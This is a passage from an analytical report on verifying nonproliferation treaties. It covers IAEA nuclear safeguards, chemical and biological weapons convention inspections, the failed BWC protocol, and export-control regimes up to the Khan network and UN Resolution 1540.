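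One remedy is to close the balance more often. The same plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. Inspectors can do this with near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator continually updates the records and estimates how much plutonium is in each tank and pipe. The gain is smaller in practice because those estimates also have errors. A thief could also take 154 g a week and have 8 kg after a year. Adding up the weekly results helps to catch this only if the errors are random, because the errors from a scale that always reads slightly low add up too.

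Inspectors also use seals and surveillance. Plutonium can leave a heavily shielded building through only a few openings, so inspectors can monitor each one with a camera and a radiation detector. These devices can detect the removal of a small amount, however much the plant processes. But they do not measure how much is inside, and if a camera fails, inspectors must rely on the material accounts.

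Japan and the IAEA also run a joint laboratory at Rokkasho, which avoids the delay of sending samples abroad. *IAEA6月理事会* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2026), a statement to the IAEA's Board, describes instruments for a new plutonium fuel factory that take measurements with no inspector present and send the data out of the plant. Engineers planned for these instruments while designing the factory. *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026), an article by an IAEA safeguards evaluator, recommends planning this early because adding equipment to a finished plant is expensive. In a reprocessing plant, adding it later may also be impossible, since nobody can enter the most radioactive areas once the plant is operating.

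### Are the goals too lenient?

An IAEA advisory group proposed the significant quantities and timeliness goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Cochran and his colleagues argue that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. They estimate that a state with advanced skills could make a small nuclear weapon, with the power of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, from 1 kg of plutonium. By their estimate, a 20,000-tonne bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, would take 3 kg with advanced skills and 6 kg with basic ones.

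The rules for low-enriched uranium also look lenient. Cochran calculates that one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 20% can yield about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which is roughly three significant quantities at that grade. The IAEA expects to detect within a year a loss of uranium enriched to just under 20%, although nine tenths of the work needed to enrich that uranium to weapons grade has already been done.

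Cochran also objects to the deadlines. American workers made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so the IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal seems reasonable to him. But the agency's goal is to detect the loss within a month, and by then the parts could be finished. Even perfect detection on the tenth day would leave no time for the Board to report to the Security Council, let alone for diplomats to stop the state. He adds that a lack of money and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require. The IAEA still uses the one-month goal and cited it in a July 2025 letter to Iran (IAEA, 2025).

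The IAEA's reply rests mostly on how it defines a significant quantity. The agency uses it as a planning figure that allows for material lost in processing, and does not present it as the least that a bomb can contain. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, makes the same distinction but accepts that the present figure may leave a gap. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about who might be trying to build a bomb. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted that figure, it would need to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to agree to pay. In the store of 400 containers, inspectors would need to sample about 274 containers instead of 175 to have a 90% chance of detection.

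The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is a fair figure for a first bomb of that design, allowing for some waste, but it is too high for a country with experienced weapon designers or access to their work. The one-month deadline for detection is harder to defend because it is longer than the IAEA's own estimate of the time needed. The risk of early detection may still deter a government that wants several bombs, since it would have to hide the diversion through many inspections.

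### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, checked the research reactor fuel and found none missing. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret bomb programme, some of them at Tuwaitha in buildings the inspectors did not visit. At other sites, engineers were installing machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and later abandoned.

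The inspectors learned the extent of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them the right to search the country. In June 1991 Iraqi guards kept them out of a military site near Fallujah. Some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving with the equipment, and others photographed the convoy while soldiers fired into the air. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also planned to build a bomb from the highly enriched fuel in its safeguarded reactors before the IAEA could react, but the war interrupted that work.

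Accounting for declared material could not have exposed the secret plants. The IAEA formally had a duty to ensure that safeguards covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not. It could also request a special inspection at an undeclared site, but only if it had reason to suspect that site, and its routine work rarely provided one. In 1993 the agency began a reform known as Programme 93+2. Some of the changes, such as swabbing surfaces in a plant for microscopic traces of uranium, needed no new legal powers. The others did, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept.

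Besides its nuclear material, a state with an Additional Protocol must declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research even where no nuclear material is involved, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They may also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. Under these rules, inspectors could have visited the buildings at Tuwaitha.

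Finding a secret plant in an unknown place is still difficult. Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer quoted by Cochran, calculated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year could fit into about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power. It would also leak very little. Inspectors are more likely to find such a plant through satellite images, trade records, a defector or another government's intelligence. Because the protocol is voluntary, a government with something to hide can decline it.

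### Looking at the state as a whole

The IAEA also changed how it decides what to inspect. From the late 1980s it had used fixed criteria, so plants of the same type with the same amount of material got the same inspections in any country. Under the state-level approach, analysts map the routes by which a particular country could obtain a significant quantity. A country might, for example, divert spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden workshop. The agency then plans inspections to cover the steps on each route, considering the country's industry, accounting system and record of cooperation.

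By the end of 2018 the agency had such plans for 130 states with comprehensive agreements, and the IAEA (2019) reported that they held 97% of the safeguarded nuclear material in all states with such agreements. Russia and some other members worried that judging whole countries would let politics into the inspections. The agency answered that it uses a fixed list of six fact-based factors and that the approach gives it no new rights. Its analysts do not try to judge whether a government intends to build a bomb, but they do have to use some judgement in deciding which routes are plausible and how much effort each deserves.

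States with an Additional Protocol can earn what the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws this conclusion only if it finds no sign that the state diverted nuclear material, misused declared plants, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It may then reduce inspections at some sites. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for 2025, its fourth in a row.

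### The conclusions for 2025

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, in a summary of the agency's yearly statement, sorts the results by type of agreement:

| Agreement | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained peaceful |
| Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material remained peaceful; work on the rest continues |
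| Comprehensive only | 32 | Declared material remained peaceful |
| Comprehensive only (Iran) | 1 | Declared material remained peaceful at sites unaffected by the June 2025 attacks; no conclusion for some others |
| Comprehensive only | 11 | No conclusion |
| Voluntary (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Safeguarded material at selected sites remained peaceful, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
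| Specific facilities (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | Safeguarded items remained peaceful |

Three more NPT parties had no safeguards agreement in force, so the IAEA could not draw any conclusions about them. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, leaving one party without an agreement in force. Including those two, 140 states now have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol.

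The 11 states without a conclusion still use an old version of the small quantities protocol, which exempts countries with little or no nuclear material from most procedures. The Board tightened the protocol's terms in 2005. The old version gives the IAEA little ability to check these states, and after waiting for many years it stopped drawing conclusions about them.

War has also affected the results. The agency again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because inspectors could not reach some Ukrainian material, but it found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that, as of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors into one of its enrichment plants.

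The IAEA gave its fullest assurance, known as the broader conclusion, to 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, or about 41%. Many of the others have no nuclear industry, so the low share is less worrying than it sounds. The broader conclusion means only that inspectors looked widely and found no sign of a problem. So far no secret weapons programme has come to light in a state while it held the conclusion, but few people suspected most of those states to begin with.

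The agency does this work with a fairly small staff. In recent years its safeguards department has had roughly 900 people, a few hundred of them inspectors. It has received about €160 million a year from the regular budget, plus voluntary contributions. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, at more than 1,300 sites. That is about 11 days per site. Massimo Aparo, the head of the department, told Madden that the department's work was more "financially strained than ever before".

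### Fuel for submarines

Comprehensive safeguards have one deliberate gap. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for such a use. The state must promise not to make explosives from it, and must agree with the IAEA on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. No state has yet used the clause.

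Australia may be the first. Under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States, it is to acquire submarines whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Outside estimates are that each reactor holds several hundred kilograms of it, more than ten significant quantities. Australia and the IAEA were still discussing the arrangement in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). Brazil, which is building its own nuclear-powered submarine, has been holding similar talks.

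The three AUKUS governments say that the reactors will arrive as sealed units that will not need refuelling during the submarine's life, and that Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. To extract the uranium, Australia would have to cut open a reactor and process highly radioactive fuel in a plant it does not have. China objects that nuclear-weapon states would be giving tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, and that paragraph 14 was never meant to cover such a transfer.

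The precedent is a bigger worry than Australia itself. Inspectors cannot follow a submarine on patrol, and navies keep their reactor designs secret, so the IAEA might not see the fuel for years. A country that enriched its own uranium could later ask for the same terms, and it would have loose material it could hide as well as fuel sealed in reactors. The risk from the precedent therefore depends largely on whether the Australian arrangement lets inspectors check the reactors on arrival, confirm between patrols that nobody has opened them, and account for the fuel when the submarines retire.

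## Chemical and biological weapons: a ban with inspections and a ban without

Chemical and biological weapons have no bottleneck like fissile material, so the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each define what they ban by its intended purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals for jobs that do not depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling rockets. The Biological Weapons Convention applies a similar test to germs and toxins.

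Phosgene, a gas that manufacturers use to make polyurethane foam, shows how the rule works. A foam factory may own thousands of tonnes of it, but an army that fills shells with it has a chemical weapon. Quantity matters because intent is hard to see, and a stock far larger than its stated purpose requires is evidence of another purpose.

The criterion also covers weapons that are not on the CWC's lists. Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks in secret. When attackers used one against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Novichoks were not on the lists, but the attack still violated the treaty. The parties later added them, effective June 2020, according to the OPCW's edition of the treaty. Chlorine is still unlisted because cities everywhere treat drinking water with it, but using it as a weapon is illegal.

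Inspectors cannot measure a purpose, however, so the CWC adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and where inspectors may routinely go. The ban itself is not limited to the listed chemicals.

### Schedules and thresholds

The schedules rank chemicals roughly by their danger as weapons and their value to industry. Schedule 1 contains agents with almost no civilian use, and a party may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry needs Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also report, because their equipment might be usable for making weapons. The inspection rules in the table come from the UK government's guide for businesses, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

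| Group | Examples | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Nearly all production; some small laboratories are exempt | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
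| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

In Britain, inspectors have visited Schedule 1 sites every two or three years on average and Schedule 2 sites every three or four.

### One chemical through the system

Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and industry now makes millions of tonnes of it a year for plastics and foam. Suppose one plant produces 50,000 tonnes a year for its own foam business.

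The owner reports to a national authority, the government office that handles the treaty, which must send a declaration to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The declaration gives the site's owner and address, the plant's main activities, the purpose of the phosgene and the amount produced, which can be given as a range, here 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. A second declaration, due 60 days before each year begins, covers planned production. The government also reports national totals, including imports and exports for each trading partner. These rules for Schedule 3 chemicals are in the verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention in Accordance with Article VI*.

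The OPCW may inspect the plant because it makes more than 200 tonnes. It picks sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each plant, and may inspect a site at most twice a year under these rules. Each country also has a yearly cap of three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites in the bottom two rows of the table, up to 20. This cap means that countries with the largest chemical industries get the thinnest coverage. A country with 100 of these sites can receive eight inspections a year, so the average site waits at least 12 years for one. A country with 1,000 can receive only 20, so the average wait is at least 50 years.

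If the OPCW picks the phosgene plant, it must tell the government at least 120 hours before the inspectors arrive. A team usually has two to four members. In Britain, officials meet them at the airport, check their equipment and escort them to the site, where staff brief them for up to three hours. The inspectors then walk through the plant, from the place where raw materials arrive to the storage tanks and waste treatment area. They want to confirm that the plant does what its owner declared, and above all that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. They can ask for samples but seldom do.

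They also compare the declaration with production records, invoices and stock counts for the previous year. This resembles the material balance that nuclear inspectors draw up, but it is much less sensitive. A 1% error at this plant would be 500 tonnes of phosgene. Declarations for Schedule 3 sites cover production but not consumption, so a company that only buys phosgene does not have to declare what it does with it.

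Inspectors may spend at most 24 hours on site, unless the government agrees to more, and then have another 24 hours to write up their preliminary findings. Small errors, such as an outdated company name, are common, and the owner corrects them in the next declaration. The serious result is an "uncertainty", which inspectors record if missing records or areas they could not enter prevent them from confirming that the plant has diverted nothing and made no Schedule 1 chemicals. The British guide describes this as very rare.

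Companies accept these visits partly because they can protect their trade secrets through managed access. They may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the number of inspectors who enter a sensitive area. They may also let the inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. If inspectors enter five of 20 similar buildings, they will miss a workshop hidden in one of them three times in four, but its owner cannot predict which five they will choose. The company must still show by other means that whatever it has covered is harmless. The guide advises British firms to use these measures sparingly, because routine use would look suspicious.

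### The challenge inspection

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites, and Iraq had exploited the same limit in the nuclear system. The convention's negotiators therefore added the challenge inspection. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any party request a short-notice inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and requires the other party to allow it.

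The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. Most international bodies need a majority to act, but here the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

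The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, in the annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets the time limits after that. At an undeclared site, the host may dispute the boundary of the area that inspectors can enter. It must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing, and the two sides may then negotiate for up to 72 hours. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of landing. With the minimum notice, five days can pass between the notice and the team's entry, which is the same as the notice period for a routine visit to the phosgene plant. For most declared plants, the wait is no more than about 39 hours. The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours.

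Five days is enough time to remove documents and equipment. To make this harder, the host must start recording departing vehicles no later than 12 hours after the team lands, which still leaves roughly the first day after the notice without any required records. The inspectors take over when they reach the site, and they may check departing trucks but not people or private cars. Chemical traces are harder to remove, since the breakdown products of some nerve agents can stay in soil for years. Inspectors may take soil and air samples just outside the boundary while they wait.

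No party has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the treaty entered into force, despite suspected violations. Researchers have documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), and the United States has accused Iran and Russia of breaking the treaty. Britain and several other countries have rehearsed the procedure with the OPCW, which shows that it is workable.

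The likelier explanation is that requesting an inspection is risky for the accuser. It has to give the reasons for its suspicion, which may expose a spy or an intercepted message. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will say it has been cleared, and the Council will consider whether the accuser abused its right and should help pay for the inspection. The accused may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's military bases. Governments can also take the milder step of demanding an explanation within ten days under Article IX, as Britain and 44 other states did with Russia in October 2021 over the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia responded with its own questions.

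No government has ever used this right, so the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation. That has probably made governments even more reluctant to make one. The lack of use also weakens the deterrent, since a government that plans to cheat has little reason to fear a request.

### The BWC's yearly reports

The BWC has a general-purpose criterion but no inspections. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange yearly reports called confidence-building measures, and in 1991 they expanded them. Each April, governments are supposed to list their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons programmes. The commitment is political, not legal. In recent years a little over half of the parties have sent a report, and nobody checks the contents.

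The Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva, collects the reports and organises meetings. As SIPRI notes, the parties set it up after their 2006 review conference. It began with three staff and has had a temporary fourth since 2023, while the OPCW employs about 500 people. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but not a suspicious laboratory.

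### VEREX and the draft protocol

In 1991, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to judge which checks on compliance were technically feasible. The experts assessed 21 measures in 1992 and 1993, including satellite images, declarations, sampling and on-site inspections. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could help distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

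Progress was slow. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) gave each party 60 days from the protocol's entry into force to make its first declaration, but that number and much of the other wording were still in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would visit some declared sites, chosen at random, with about two weeks' notice, and could investigate suspected breaches. It would need a majority vote of its council to investigate a suspect facility, whereas a CWC challenge inspection goes ahead unless the CWC's Executive Council stops it.

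On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons programme can look much like vaccine production or ordinary research. The visits could also expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and biotechnology companies, which Wasil and colleagues emphasise in their account of the rejection. American officials also worried that other countries would use the protocol to attack US export controls.

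Supporters of the protocol, including Britain and other European countries, answered that even without providing certainty, declarations and visits would make cheating harder and give governments grounds for asking questions. On secrecy, they pointed out that the host would control access during routine visits, and that chemical companies had lived with tougher inspections since 1997. They also argued that the draft left national export controls in place. Some critics of the American position added that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits, partly because the pharmaceutical industry wanted them, and were now rejecting the draft for being weak. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects. The government called them defensive and legal, but critics suspected it had not wanted to declare them.

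Mahley was probably right that inspectors would often fail to prove a violation, but he did not show that the alternative, no inspection at all, would catch more violators. The point about trade secrets is harder to dismiss, because a single sample of an engineered microbe can reveal years of a company's work. The other parties could have adopted the protocol without the United States, but they chose not to, and the negotiations ended.

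### The working group in late 2026

A review conference in 2022 set up a working group to try again. The group decides by consensus, so a single party can block its report. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would leave inspections to a second working group, which would also consider mandatory declarations, investigations of suspected breaches and a possible permanent organisation, and would report to the review conference due in 2032. The draft would also enlarge the support unit from four staff to seven and create one body to review new science and another to promote peaceful cooperation.

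Delegates have revised the text several times since. By the end of their August 2026 session they had agreed 93.5% of it, formally or informally (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). Agreement was further off than this figure suggests, because some of the hardest issues remained and any delegation may withdraw its consent to individual paragraphs if the whole report fails. Delegates had settled nearly all of the verification section, but the United States had questioned the words "legally-binding", and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Delegates also still disagreed about how freely states may restrict exports of biological materials and know-how (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026).

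The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the BWC still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). In August, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the December session fully succeeded, the BWC would still have no inspectors for years.

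### Would inspectors have found Biopreparat?

People who want inspections usually cite the Soviet Union. It was one of the three governments that kept the BWC's official records, and it was expanding its own biological weapons programme around the time it ratified the treaty in 1975. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose institutes and factories made real medicines but also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

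Western governments had some warning of the Soviet programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the matter under the BWC, but the treaty had no inspectors, so the parties could not settle it. The programme's scale became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the case exposed the weakness of a treaty that relies on self-reporting.

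The BWC failed to expose Biopreparat, and inspectors might have failed too. A partial test came in January 1991, when the Soviet government let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites. Pasechnik had already told Western officials what went on there. The experts saw production equipment too large for the research their hosts described, and a chamber that seemed built for testing germ weapons. But the hosts had cleared some rooms in advance, restricted sampling and offered a peaceful explanation for almost everything. The visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, but without proof that would have persuaded a sceptical government.

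Inspectors making a random visit under the 2001 draft would probably have found less, because they would have had to give two weeks' notice and would have had no defector to guide them. The declarations might have achieved more than the visits. Some of Biopreparat's sites were large, guarded complexes that satellites could photograph, so the Soviet Union would have had to explain them in its declarations or risk another state asking why it had left them out. Its military plants would have been harder for it to deal with, but Russia kept those closed even when it exchanged visits with Britain and the United States in the 1990s.

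The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention also gives reason for caution about relying on inspections. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. The nerve agent attack in Salisbury came less than six months later. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. If Britain was right, a Russian chemical weapons programme had survived twenty years of declarations and inspections.

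Inspections would probably have raised suspicion of Biopreparat earlier and forced the Soviet Union to run a smaller programme, but would not have proved a violation. They might also have weakened the Soviet motive for the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was hiding a programme of its own until he toured the old American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. But the Soviet Union resisted on-site inspection for most of the Cold War, and there might have been no treaty if the other governments had insisted on it in 1972.

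### How rare inspection is

Independent inspection is the exception in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance is checked. The largest group, nearly 40%, had no oversight. The others provided for consultation, self-reporting or independent verification. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

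These rough numbers came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 people worked with databases from Uppsala University. The count gives a minor regional pact the same weight as the NPT. The zero for the 2000s is doubtful, since five Central Asian states signed a treaty in 2006 that requires IAEA safeguards and an Additional Protocol. A careful recount is more likely to confirm the figure of nearly 40%, because it is fairly easy to tell from a treaty's text whether it provides for any oversight. But the sample includes treaties from before any international inspectorate existed, so the share among modern agreements may be lower.

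## Export controls on the means of production

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before it sells equipment abroad that could be used for forbidden work. They apply earlier than inspections, in which inspectors look for such work in a country that already has the equipment. EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of the goods the EU sold to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

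The legal basis for nuclear export controls is Article III(2) of the NPT, which covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material. The negotiators did not define that phrase, so fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered. They wrote a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards.

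The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), a collection of the main documents, includes the committee's own history. The committee's members decided that the list would not be legally binding, but promised one another to apply it through their national laws. 39 states now take part. The four main supplier groups work in much the same way.

### How a sale goes through

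Suppose a German company receives an order for a high-precision machine tool from a trading firm abroad. The tool could make car parts or centrifuge parts. Germany belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose 48 member governments have agreed on two lists. The trigger list covers goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. The dual-use list covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, including this machine tool.

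The company must therefore apply to the German licensing office, which asks who will use the tool and for what. The NSG, which has no formal secretariat, takes no part in decisions on individual sales. If German officials suspect that the trading firm will pass the tool to a weapons programme, they refuse the licence and notify the other NSG members. If the firm then tries an Italian manufacturer, Italy can still approve the sale, but it has agreed to consult Germany first.

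The firm might instead order a slightly less precise tool that falls just outside the list. German officials can then use a catch-all rule, which lets them require a licence for an unlisted item if they believe it may be for a nuclear weapons programme. A listed item needs a licence whoever is buying, but the catch-all rule works only if somebody suspects the buyer.

Lists also go out of date. NSG members agree on changes every year but send them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years, most recently in April 2026. Each government chooses whether to apply a change when members agree on it or when it is officially published, according to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). A change agreed in 2023 could therefore have taken effect in one member state almost three years before it did in another.

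### The four supplier groups

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | Missile Technology Control Regime | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding event | India's nuclear test, 1974; first meetings in 1975 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran; first meeting in 1985 | Seven industrial states' worry about missiles that could carry nuclear weapons; rules announced in 1987 | End of the Cold War export controls on the Soviet bloc; agreed in 1995, set up in 1996 |
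| Members | 48 | 42 and the EU | 35 | 42 |
| Subject | Nuclear goods and related dual-use goods | Chemicals, germs, toxins and equipment for making them | Missiles, drones and their parts | Conventional arms and other dual-use goods |
| Must the buyer accept full safeguards? | Yes, for trigger-list goods sold to non-nuclear-weapon states, with an exemption for India | No | No | No |
| Russia and China | Both members | Neither | Russia only | Russia only |

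India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. They could not use Zangger's committee because they wanted France to take part, and France was not then in the NPT. They published their guidelines in 1978, and the group did almost nothing more until 1991.

Iraq's secret nuclear programme revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Iraq had bought industrial goods that were not on the trigger list and used them to build equipment that was on it. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the NSG's members added the dual-use list and the duty to consult after a refusal. They also began to require comprehensive (or "full-scope") safeguards. Until then, a buyer outside the NPT could accept inspections on an imported reactor and run an uninspected plant next door. Two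 years later, the members agreed that even with full safeguards, a supplier should approve a sale only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

The other groups have no comparable condition because they have no equivalent of IAEA safeguards. No treaty bans missiles in general, so the missile group's export rules, unlike the NSG's, do not support a wider agreement. States can also follow a group's rules without joining. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as recognised "unilateral adherents", and in 2025 Albania and Montenegro promised to follow the Australia Group's rules in the same way (Australia Group, 2026).

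The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War body through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from communist countries. Any CoCom member could block another's sale. CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in 1993, partly to give Russia access to high technology, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. Russia, which had been CoCom's main target, helped found the new arrangement. Wassenaar members cannot block each other's sales, but any member can block a change to the lists of controlled goods.

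### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. In 1975 he took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, where he later ran an enrichment programme. Pakistani agents bought much of its equipment from firms in Western Europe, often as parts not yet on any export control list. From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners used many of the same contacts to sell the technology to others.

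Iran bought designs and centrifuge parts from Khan. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when Khan was exposed. Libya ordered an entire enrichment plant with about 10,000 centrifuges and received documents on how to build a bomb. All three countries were in the NPT when they began dealing with Khan.

The sellers divided the work among several kinds of country. Pakistan, which was outside both the NPT and the NSG, provided the designs and some used machines. A factory in Malaysia, which had no comprehensive law on strategic exports, made parts. Trading companies in Dubai, a port with light controls, received goods and sent them on with new paperwork. Engineers and firms in Germany, Switzerland, South Africa and Turkey also took part, though all four countries were in the NSG by 2000. Their licensing offices could not refuse a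 sale to Libya if the papers listed a customer in Dubai.

British and American intelligence agencies exposed the network after watching it for several years and recruiting people inside it. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and that December it announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. It then handed over equipment and records. IAEA inspectors had meanwhile found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which the Iranians blamed on second-hand imported parts. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question Khan, so it remains unclear how much its officials knew.

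Requiring full-scope safeguards would not have stopped these sales, because Iran and Libya both had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA and so met the NSG's condition on paper. The network succeeded because it could make goods in countries with weak laws and hide the buyer from officials in countries with strong ones.

Governments responded to both problems. The NSG adopted its catch-all rule in 2004, and in 2005 its members made effective export controls in the buyer's country a condition for nuclear supply. Pakistan passed an export control law in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. These laws let officials stop a suspicious shipment, but officials still need a tip or an alert licensing officer to identify it.

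### Resolution 1540

The broadest change came on 28 April 2004, when the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. President Bush had called for such a resolution the previous September, before the seizure of the *BBC China*, but Khan's confession made it much easier to argue for. The Council used its power to bind all UN members, so the resolution also applies to states outside the NPT.

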